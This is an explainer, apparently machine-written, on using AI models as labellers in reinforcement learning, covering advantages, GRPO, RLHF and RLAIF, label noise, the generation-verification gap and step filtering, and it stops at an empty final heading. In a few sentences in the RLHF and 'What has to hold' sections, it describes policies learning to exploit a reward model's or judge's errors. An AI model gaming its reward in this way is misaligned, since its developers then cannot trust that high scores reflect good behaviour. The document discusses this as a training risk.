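# Using AI Feedback Models in Place of Human or Oracle Labels in Reinforcement Learning

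## What is a feedback model, and whose labels does it replace?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making the actions that scored well more likely. In a video game, the game supplies the scores. For a chatbot, companies have mostly paid people to read answers and pick the better one. A feedback model is an AI model that does this judging instead. The training algorithm uses its judgments of the learning system's behaviour as labels.

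The main reason to use AI feedback is that it costs less than human labels. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a serious human preference dataset at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and adds that as of 2026 many new projects use AI feedback or ready-made scoring models instead of human data. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But training reinforces whatever the labels reward, including mistakes. How accurate the labels need to be depends on what is being labeled.

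### One kitchen task

*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household agent instructed to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge. It notes that GPT-4 can work out the milestones unaided: find the lettuce, slice it, wash it, and put it in the fridge.

At each step the agent receives a description of the scene and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The *reward* here is 1 if a clean slice ends up in the fridge and 0 otherwise. The agent receives it only at the end, perhaps after thirty steps, with no information about which steps led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

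The usual way to share out credit is the *advantage*. In the notation of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, V(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s if the policy carries on as usual, and Q(s,a) is the same expectation once the agent has taken action a. Then

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

With a reward of 0 or 1, V and Q are simply chances of success. Suppose the agent stands at the counter holding an unwashed slice, and its habits are these:

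| Action | Probability under the policy | Chance of success afterwards, Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sink | 0.6 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Go to the fridge | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Go to the stove | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

V is the average of the third column weighted by the second, which gives 0.42 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.55. Going to the sink therefore raises the chance of success by 0.15, to 0.70. This advantage depends on the policy as well as the action. If the agent learns to go to the sink every time and nothing else changes, V rises to 0.70 and going there has an advantage of zero. A label of "+0.15" therefore goes out of date as the agent improves, whereas "washing the lettuce helps" remains true.

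### Copying an expert, or learning from scores

Imitation learning needs an expert who can already do the task. In behavioural cloning, its simplest form, the expert performs the task many times and the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. But the recordings only cover situations that experts reach. An agent that has dropped the lettuce behind the stove, for example, has no demonstration of what to do next. Online imitation learning addresses this by having the expert name the right action in each situation the learner reaches, so the expert is needed throughout training.

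In reinforcement learning, an agent uses a score to learn which actions to take. The common methods raise an action's probability when its advantage is positive and lower it when the advantage is negative. The true advantage is unknown, so the algorithm uses an estimate. Schulman and colleagues distinguish noise in this estimate, which increases the number of samples needed, from bias, which can leave the policy at a poor solution however many samples it gets. Label errors act roughly like noise when they are random and like bias when they are systematic.

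Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, just to estimate V. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, and computes

advantage of answer i = (score of i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose the kitchen agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In the basic version, every step gets the same number as the whole attempt, including any unnecessary trip to an empty drawer. If the labeller wrongly labels one of the failures a success, the two real successes drop to +1.29 and the mislabelled failure also gets +1.29, so training reinforces every step the agent took in it.

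GRPO also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) still compares its method against GRPO's advantage formula, with a small constant added to the denominator.

### Three kinds of label

A verdict on the kitchen agent can take three forms, and different people or programs used to supply each.

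"Going to the sink helped" is an *action label*. So is naming the action that would have been right. These labels came from expert demonstrators, or from trainers who watched the agent and corrected it. According to *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a demonstration carries a lot of information but often requires an expert and remote-control equipment, while a yes-or-no score is easy to give but carries little information. *CueLearner* trains a feedback model on corrections such as "more to the left", then uses the model in place of the trainer. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training steps by about a third, and yes-or-no scores needed five times as many labels to do the same. Most of the corrections came from programs, because the experiments had too many repeated runs for a human to label. The program was an already trained player for billiards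 and a path planner for robot navigation. Labels from a trusted standard like these programs are called *oracle labels*.

A *preference label* records which of two attempts is better. For example, both might end with clean lettuce in the fridge, but one might also leave the tap running. Paid annotators have provided most of these labels, partly because people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. The label doesn't show how much better the preferred attempt was or which step made the difference.

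An *advantage label* is the "+0.15" from the table. A human annotator probably couldn't give that number with any confidence, but it can be estimated in a simulator by running the policy many times from the counter, doing the same with the first move fixed to "go to the sink", and subtracting the first success rate from the second. A precise estimate takes many runs. With 100 of each kind, the standard error on the difference is still about 0.07, half the size of the effect.

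For written answers, the closest equivalent to a simulator is an automatic test, which runs the program or checks the final number. GRPO turns the test's passes and failures into advantages. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that such tests usually capture a narrow notion of quality and do not measure tone or helpfulness. An AI labeller is most tempting where no test exists and human judgement costs money.

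### Where the AI labeller enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard recipe for turning preferences into a better chatbot. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried it out at OpenAI with 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and a language model learned to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
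2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a *reward model* learned to predict their choices (33,000 prompts).
3. Reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly (31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all).

The second step usually assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 1 point higher than B, it wins about 73% of the time. The third step normally penalizes the policy for moving far from the starting model, because otherwise the policy will learn to produce answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors.

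In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human labeller at step 2. It reads the two answers and picks one, and the other steps stay the same. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a human prefers A with the probability that an AI does. People still decide what the model should look for, because they write its instructions.

### A large judge or a small copy

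Zhong and colleagues considered it too slow and too expensive to ask a large model after every step in the kitchen whether the step helped. Instead, they collected GPT-4's judgments on a batch of recorded attempts and trained a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, to reproduce them. They call this smaller model a language feedback model.

A small copy adds its own errors to the large model's. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the copy matched GPT-4 using the F1 score, which combines the share of GPT-4's "yes" verdicts that the copy reproduces with the share of the copy's "yes" verdicts that GPT-4 agrees with (100 is perfect). The copy scored 93.2 in a simulated kitchen and 83.7 on simulated science experiments, but only 43.9 on finding a route through street photographs. These scores measure only agreement with GPT-4, so a copy could score high even if GPT-4 were wrong.

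The same choice exists for preferences. A reward model trained on AI labels is a small copy of the judge, and Lee and colleagues observe that it becomes outdated because it learned from the initial policy's answers, and the policy soon writes different ones. Their alternative has the large model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This removes the copying error but requires a call to the large model for every answer the policy produces.

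### Measuring a labeller

Two rates describe a labeller that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good outputs it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR. *Agreement* is a cruder measure, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of items on which the labeller's verdict matches the reference label.

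If 40 of an agent's 100 steps help, and a labeller accepts 36 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60, its TPR is 0.90, its FPR is 0.10, and its agreement with the correct labels is 90%. If a weaker agent takes 100 steps and only 5 help, a labeller with the same TPR and FPR still has 90% agreement on average. But it now accepts an average of 4.5 good steps and 9.5 bad ones, so about two thirds of the steps it accepts are bad. A labeller that rejected every step would reach 95% agreement on this weaker agent, but the agent would learn nothing from its labels.

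*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory over long tasks, checked its AI judge against human verdicts on 300 answers and found 92.67% accuracy, or 22 mistakes. Anyone who wants to train on the verdicts also needs to know how many of those mistakes were wrong answers accepted and how many were right answers rejected.

### The human labels are noisy too

Unlike the human checkers in *AMA-Bench*, people who judge preferences have no reference answer, and they disagree a lot. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) gathered published disagreement rates in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* and concluded that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs in use are noisy. Several of their figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compared GPT-4 with human judges on 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench) and on votes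 from a public website (Chatbot Arena). The table below combines these figures with rates from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from Ouyang and colleagues, and from *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following.

| Task | Human against human | AI labeller against human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties left out | 19% | 15% (GPT-4) | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
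| MT-Bench, ties counted | 37% | 34% (GPT-4) | same |
| Chatbot Arena, ties left out | – | 13% (GPT-4) | same |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 28% | 22% (PaLM 2) | *Learning to summarize from human feedback*; Gao and colleagues |
| Prompts from OpenAI customers | 23–27% | – | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Instruction following | 33% | 33–35% (GPT-4 Turbo) | *HREF* |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | – | about 28–30% (PaLM 2) | Gao and colleagues |

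The 37% for MT-Bench counts ties as a third option, so it isn't the rate at which labels favour the wrong response. Gao and colleagues attribute the human figures to crowd workers, but the 58 labellers were mostly graduate students. Their range for AI noise on Chatbot Arena starts at 22%, which is inconsistent with the 13% in the original source. PaLM 2's 22% on summaries is lower than the human 28% partly because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human annotator was confident.

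Raw agreement also overstates reliability, since two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found 82.7% agreement between humans on MT-Bench, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and its customary threshold for reliability is 0.8. Agreement also depends on the form of the question. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable and 72% of the time on which of two answers was better.

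The rate at which two people disagree overstates how often either is wrong. If each errs independently at rate e, they disagree at rate 2e(1 − e), so the 19% disagreement on MT-Bench corresponds to an error rate of about 11% each. For summaries, there is some evidence that errors are roughly independent. Taking the majority label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% or so expected if the labellers' and researchers' errors were all independent.

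On the same assumption, a perfect labeller would agree with a single MT-Bench judge only 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% is close to that. Shared bias could also produce high agreement. If GPT-4 and the graduate students both overrate long answers, they will agree on the pairs where this leads both to the wrong choice.

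## Why should a model's labels be good enough to learn from?

The usual argument for training on a model's labels has four premises:

1. Pretrained models know a lot about what success looks like, because they have read about so many tasks.
2. Judging is often easier than doing, so a model can recognise good behaviour that it couldn't produce.
3. Labels from a model are cheap, so developers can buy them in bulk.
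4. Learning from many labels averages out some of their errors.

If these conditions hold, a policy can become good at a task by learning from labels that are often wrong, and it might even outperform the model that produced them.

Averaging labels greatly reduces random errors. If a judge picks the better of two attempts 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 labels on the same pair is right about 98% of the time. A reward model gets a similar benefit by fitting thousands of comparisons. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a judge's preference for longer answers.

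"Cheap" here means cheaper than human labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that an AI's comparison can cost more than an AI's answer, because the judge has to read several answers first. If the judge can already do the task well, it may be cheaper to have it write answers for the policy to imitate. So the argument depends mostly on answers being easier to judge than to write.

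### Acting and labelling in four environments

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested language models both as agents and as labellers. GPT-4o acted directly in each environment, using step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. Less capable open models (Llama 3 for text, PaliGemma for images) supplied the labels. The labelling model compared two moments from recorded attempts and picked the one that showed more progress towards the goal, or neither. A reward model trained on these choices then supplied an agent's only rewards.

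| Environment | Task | Which did better? | Accuracy at predicting the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | Five web tasks, such as ticking checkboxes | About equal | 65% |
| Wordle | Guess a hidden word from coloured hints | Labelling | 28% |
| NetHack | Explore a dungeon with a limited view | Labelling | 0% |
| MetaWorld | Control a robot arm from camera images | Labelling | – |

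Agents trained on the model's labels averaged 89.93 across the four environments, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The first figure includes some extra training for PaliGemma on the robot tasks. Klissarov and colleagues also tried other ways of getting rewards from a model, such as asking it for a score or having it write a reward function in code, but only preference labels worked in every environment.

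Klissarov and colleagues argue that direct action did poorly because language models often can't predict what their actions will do. They gave a model the current observation and an action, and asked which of two next observations was the real one. They also asked which of two actions had led from one observation to the next. The model did poorly on both tests. The last column of the table shows its results when it had to write out the next observation itself. Some of those failures are unavoidable, since nobody can predict Wordle's hints without knowing the hidden word. Klissarov and colleagues also suspect that other factors contributed to the Wordle result.

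A judge can rank scenes without information about what each action does. The knowledge that keys open doors is enough to rank a scene in which the agent holds a key above one in which it doesn't, and the agent can find out by trial and error which button picks up a key. Klissarov and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward model rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. The agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps that a similar agent needed when rewarded only at the goal.

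The comparison slightly favours the agents that learned from labels, because they could practise in each environment and GPT-4o could not. The experiment shows that a model can judge progress usefully even when it chooses actions poorly, but it doesn't measure how much easier judging is than acting. Current models act much better than GPT-4o did in 2024, so the difference is probably smaller now.

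### How often is judging easier?

Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was already comparing how well a model generates, judges and critiques answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a formal definition for questions with one correct answer. Let Acc_gen be the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and Acc_ver the chance that a verifier picks a correct answer out of n samples. There is a positive gap when

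Acc_ver > Acc_gen.

The verifier can be as simple as a majority vote over the model's own answers. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of values, the most common answer will nearly always be the right one. If it makes the same mistake the other 60% of the time, the most common answer will be that mistake. On three of the paper's test sets, majority voting was more accurate than the model's individual answers were on average, so the model could have learned something from the answers chosen by vote.

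Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap:

- Computational: a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve is the P versus NP question, which is still open.
- Aesthetic: readers can recognise great prose that they couldn't write.
- Factual: a name is easier to recognise than to recall.

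Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by training eight open models on invented facts. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than recall. The gap also appears in frontier models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

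That is a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.12, so Youden's index is 0.68. If half of GPT 5.4's answers were right and it filtered them at these rates, about 87% of those it kept would be right. The real figure would probably be lower, because Davidson and colleagues made their false scores by altering the true ones, whereas a model filtering its own answers has to reject mistakes it is prone to make.

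The gap doesn't appear everywhere. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), it depends on the problem's difficulty and on the generator's and verifier's abilities. The survey also finds that models tend to favour their own outputs. Sharma and colleagues, citing earlier work, even suggest that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad.

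Small models have particular trouble producing labels good enough to learn from. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters could train itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but its own feedback wasn't good enough to extend those gains to puzzles with six to eight. A model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct answers into incorrect ones when it revised them. Models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with oracle labels. The paper notes that other researchers have found self-improvement in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold seems to depend on the task and the model family.

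### Why use a judge that adds no information?

In practice, training a policy with a reward model usually works better than training it directly on preference labels, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions both methods produce the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions.

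To look for the reason, they compared two ways of training a summarization policy on the same human preferences. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair and lowers that of the other. In the second, they trained a reward model on the preferences, used it to rank 25 summaries per prompt sampled from the policy, and then applied DPO to the best and worst summaries. Both policies started from the same model and took the same number of training steps, but GPT-4o preferred the summaries of the policy trained with the reward model. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned directly from the same preferences.

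Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the benefit. Nearly tripling the training data with extra prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't come simply from having more samples. The explanation that held up best was that a judge is simpler to learn than a policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

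In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes only has to learn that a good route reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a policy that walks the maze has to learn the right direction in every cell. Preferences that are enough to teach the rule may be far too few to teach all the directions. But once the judge has learned the rule, reinforcement learning can use it to work out the directions with computation instead of more labels.

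The same reasoning suggests how a model can benefit from its own feedback. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this training as making a model's behaviour consistent with its own evaluations. The model then learns to do what it can already recognise as good. But consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that rates everything it does as good is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with training on real data or external rewards.

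### What has to hold

Even when judging is easier than doing, the argument needs six further assumptions.

To give good labels, a model has to recognize what it is judging. On the MetaWorld task sweep-into, agents trained on PaliGemma's labels succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues found that PaliGemma was poor at recognizing what the images showed. After they trained it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o, agents trained on its new labels did much better.

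A model's labels have to be right more than half the time. If each label is independent and right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 25 labels is right about 15% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the result worse. Unfamiliar rules can cause this failure. Klissarov and colleagues invented "Eldrow", a version of Wordle with a different colour code, and found that the model's preferences had little to do with real progress until they added hints about the new rules to the prompt. Adding a second judge may help less than expected. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on stock market data, but failed on the same items more than twice as often as chance would predict.

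The policy must sometimes produce good behaviour, because labels can only reinforce what the policy tries. Sharma and colleagues show this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A weak student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher's around the 80th. The student trains on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, all labelled with the true reward. It improves but still ends up worse than a policy that imitates the teacher, because its own samples contained no very good answers.

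A judge's labels are good enough to learn from only if the policy can't learn to trigger the judge's errors. If the judge labels wrong answers as correct when they sound confident, training will reward confidence, and labeling errors that were rare at the start can become common.

The labels have to stay valid as the policy changes. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues wanted labels that would encourage exploration, so they told the model to prefer play without repetition. This worked when they collected labels during training, but performance collapsed when they collected them in advance, probably because the policy had changed so much in the meantime. The judge's knowledge can also go out of date. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

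Finally, the judge must apply the standard that the designers intended. The prompt for NetHack told the model to prefer play that maximizes the score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. Labels that follow that standard perfectly could still train an agent that never finishes the game.

For questions of value, it may not be clear whose standard to use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for human annotators. They can apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. An AI judge could apply the designers' views if its instructions are good, and it could provide evidence on subjects where it is reliable. But it is hard to see how it could have authority, which on Coyne's account comes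 from who the annotators are and not from whether they are right.

### Is it only copying a stronger model?

Sharma and colleagues argue that much of the reported success of AI feedback comes from distillation, in which a weaker model acquires the abilities of a stronger one. In popular training recipes, the model first imitated answers by GPT-3.5 and then learned from preference labels by GPT-4. The improvement in the second step might have come from the feedback or from the switch to a better teacher.

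To separate the two, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several base models in two ways. In the feedback version, the model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to learn from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. In the imitation version, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Using GPT-4 as the evaluator should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

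Feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of the base models, compared with imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for all of them. And when GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first step, the feedback added little or nothing. With Mistral 7B they also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Training with GPT-4 (Mistral 7B) | Gain in win rate, in points |
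|---|---|
| Preference labels, DPO | 14.43 |
| Preference labels, PPO, best of five settings | 3.36 |
| Imitating GPT-4's answers | about 20 |

Sharma and colleagues think the low PPO result may be due to their limited computing budget.

AI feedback can help even when the labeller isn't larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues found that AI labels improved a policy over its supervised starting point when both models were the same size (PaLM 2 XS, according to Google DeepMind slides). Equal size doesn't guarantee equal ability, but it makes distillation a less likely explanation for the improvement. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) goes further by training a deliberately weak model on some labelled preferences, then using it to label a much larger set. The paper argues that for some tasks, the most capable models don't give significantly better feedback.

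The results of Klissarov and colleagues are harder to explain as distillation. GPT-4o played NetHack badly, so imitating it would have produced a bad player, while an agent trained on labels from the less capable Llama 3 played much better. Sharma and colleagues studied chatbot answers, which GPT-4 could write at least as well as it could judge. On tasks like that, imitation is a sensible first step. Sharma and colleagues accept that feedback could still be worthwhile if its labels are good and the policy's samples include good enough answers. Feedback also remains an option for developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to imitate.

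## How does a model label single actions?

Developers can ask a labelling model what the agent should have done at a given step, or whether the step helped. When the kitchen agent carries its unwashed slice to the stove, the answer to the first question is "go to the sink", and training teaches the agent to do that instead. The answer to the second is "no", and training leaves the step out. The model has to be able to do the task, at least one move at a time, to answer the first question, but only has to recognise progress to answer the second.

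### Asking what the agent should have done

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the classic form of online imitation learning. It starts with behavioural cloning. After each round of the learner's own attempts, DAgger adds the expert's new labels to the old ones and trains the learner on all of them. In early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that a weak learner doesn't spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

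Ross and colleagues also proved how much this can help. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the share of situations in which the learner's action differs from the expert's. With behavioural cloning, the learner can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert, because one mistake can leave it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the attempt. With 30 steps and an ε of 1%, that is 9 extra mistakes. With DAgger, the bound is uTε plus a constant, where u is the furthest that one wrong action can set the learner back if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover by losing one step, u is 1 and uTε is 0.3. If the learner can make a mistake that can't be undone, such as ruining the only lettuce in the kitchen, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

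Both bounds are relative to the expert's own performance. They promise little when the expert is a language model that can't do the task.

### Asking whether the step helped

Zhong and colleagues built their method around the second question. It has six steps:

1. **Put the scene into words.** The kitchen simulator (ALFWorld) and the science simulator (ScienceWorld) already provide text. For Touchdown, where the agent finds its way through street photographs, a program cuts each photograph into patches and matches each patch to a phrase such as "red brick building". It then writes a description of what lies in each direction.
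2. **Run the policy.** It has already learned from several thousand demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It makes one attempt in each training environment.
3. **Ask GPT-4.** One query covers a stretch of up to 20 steps, including the result of each action. GPT-4 answers whether the player is on the right track and, if so, lists the steps that helped.
4. **Train the feedback model.** The small model learns to predict GPT-4's verdict on each step, from equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful ones.
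5. **Filter.** The policy makes new attempts, and the feedback model approves each step for which "yes" is more probable than "no".
6. **Imitate and repeat.** The policy trains on the approved steps together with the original demonstrations, then starts the next round from step 5.

Write x for the instruction, v for the description of the last 20 steps, a for the action and y\* for GPT-4's verdict. The feedback model f and the policy π then minimise

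feedback loss = −Σ log f(y\* | x, v, a), summed over the steps GPT-4 labelled;

policy loss = −Σ log π(a | x, v), summed over the approved steps of all rounds and the demonstrations.

The policy loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, except that many of the actions are the policy's own. It is also close to reinforcement learning, but it multiplies each log-probability by 1 for an approved step and 0 for a rejected one, instead of by an advantage. Training therefore never directly lowers the probability of a rejected action. The action becomes less likely only if training makes other actions more likely in similar situations.

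### Verdicts against predicted actions

Zhong and colleagues compared the feedback model with two ways of copying GPT-4's choices. In the first, the policy played for some steps and GPT-4 then picked the next action. This method and the feedback model could each use up to 100,000 output tokens from GPT-4 (a token is a word or part of one). In the second, a version of DAgger, GPT-4 looked back over part of the attempt and wrote the action it would have chosen at each step. GPT-4 labelled as many examples this way as it had judged for the feedback model.

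| Share of test tasks completed (%) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting by itself | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Imitating GPT-4's predicted actions | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| DAgger with GPT-4 as the expert | 55.2 | 22.5 | 50.2 |
| Imitating approved steps | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after one round in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
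| After two rounds | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |
| *Average number of possible actions* | *30* | *1,900* | *2* |

Filtering in the training environments raised completion by only 1.3 to 2.2 points over behavioural cloning, though this is more than the variation between training runs. The gains were larger when the policy practised in the test environments, where the feedback model labelled its steps without new demonstrations or GPT-4 queries. Zhong and colleagues did not give the other methods the same practice, so the last two rows of results show the value of a cheap, reusable labeller rather than an advantage of verdicts over actions.

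The equal token budget makes the comparison fair in terms of token use, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. GPT-4 can approve a step by writing "Step 28", and the steps it leaves off the list are labeled without using any tokens. Once trained, the feedback model can also label any number of further steps without GPT-4. The DAgger row is closer to a label-for-label comparison, and there the predicted actions did even worse.

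The top row of the table suggests why. GPT-4 completed about 3% of tasks at best, so its actions added bad examples to good demonstrations. When GPT-4 gives verdicts instead, every action comes from a policy that already completes around half the tasks. A wrong approval makes the policy more likely to repeat something it was already doing, while a wrong action from GPT-4 may teach it a new mistake.

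The choice between judging an action and naming the right one also depends on how many actions are possible. In Touchdown the agent usually has two ways to go, so labeling one as wrong identifies the other as right, and both kinds of label are about equally hard to produce. In ScienceWorld there are about 1,900 possible actions at each step. Naming the right one would give the policy far more information than a yes or no, but GPT-4 would have to find it first. Judging an action the policy has already taken is no harder than it is with two. Several actions may also be equally good. A verdict can approve whichever one the agent took, but training the policy to imitate a single named action makes the others less likely.

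The results fit this explanation only roughly. Approved steps beat GPT-4's predicted actions by 1.7 points in Touchdown and by 8.1 points in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, although ScienceWorld has about 60 times as many actions as ALFWorld. They beat DAgger by 24.6 points in ScienceWorld and by 9 to 10 points in the other two environments. The three environments also differ in many other ways, so these results can't isolate the effect of the number of actions.

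### How often were the verdicts right?

Zhong and colleagues manually checked the labels from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model, on ten stretches of play from each environment.

| Share of approved steps that really helped | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% (22 of 22) | 78% (38 of 49) | 81% (22 of 27) |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% (18 of 56) | 48% (38 of 79) | 39% (24 of 62) |

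Zhong and colleagues call these figures true and false positives, but each is a share of the approved steps. They don't show the true or false positive rates, because nobody counted the helpful steps that the models failed to approve.

Llama 2 approved too many actions. When the task was to clean a bar of soap and put it on the counter, for example, it tended to approve opening and closing cabinets. Policies trained on its labels completed 56.0% of tasks in ALFWorld, 47.0% in ScienceWorld and 56.5% in Touchdown. In ALFWorld and Touchdown, this is worse than the cloned policy without further training. In ScienceWorld, it is almost as good as training on GPT-4's labels, although only 48% of the steps Llama 2 approved were helpful. Filtering improves the data whenever the labeller approves helpful steps at a higher rate than unhelpful ones, and helpful steps may have made up less than 48% of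 those the ScienceWorld agent took.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a language model as a critic of programming agents and compared its labels with human ones on 444 steps. The critic sorted steps into good, unnecessary and harmful, and matched the human label 59% of the time. It recognised 84% of the good steps but only 28% of the harmful ones. The published scores imply that keeping only the steps it called good raised the share of good steps from about 57% to 66%, but let through more than half of the unnecessary and harmful ones. The paper concludes from its training results that even such a filter is better than keeping every step or discarding the whole attempt.

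Other projects filter the steps of *successful* attempts, which often contain detours. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) has an evaluator mark each step of a phone-using agent as reasonable or unreasonable, and trains only on the reasonable ones. *WebSTAR* (2025) similarly uses OpenAI's o4-mini to grade each step of a web-browsing agent. It keeps the rejected steps as context, so the policy sees earlier mistakes without learning to make them. The filtering left about half of the training data and consistently improved performance.

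### Actions the agent never tries

Accept-or-reject labels can reinforce only actions the policy tries. If a kitchen agent always takes the unwashed slice to the fridge or the stove and never goes to the sink, an accurate feedback model rejects both moves and leaves nothing to imitate. A single label giving the correct action, "go to the sink", would help. Zhong and colleagues largely avoid this problem by starting from demonstrations.

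Filtering also wastes information because the policy learns nothing from the discarded samples (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

*Policy Adaptation from Foundation Model Feedback* (Ge, Macaluso and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use a robot's failed attempts as training data. A robot told to "put the flower in the orange bowl" might put a star in a yellow bowl instead. A model that matches images to text compares the scene before and after the attempt and changes the instruction to "put the star in the yellow bowl", so the failure becomes a correct example of a different task. The matching model picked the right instruction for 99.3% of the recordings from a simulated room it had not seen in training. Training on relabelled attempts raised success at packing unfamiliar objects from 48.4% to 63.8%. Ge and colleagues reasoned that a model's ability to recognise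 actions carries over to new settings better than a policy's ability to perform them. But this method too can only teach the robot about things it has already done.

### When the expert is good enough

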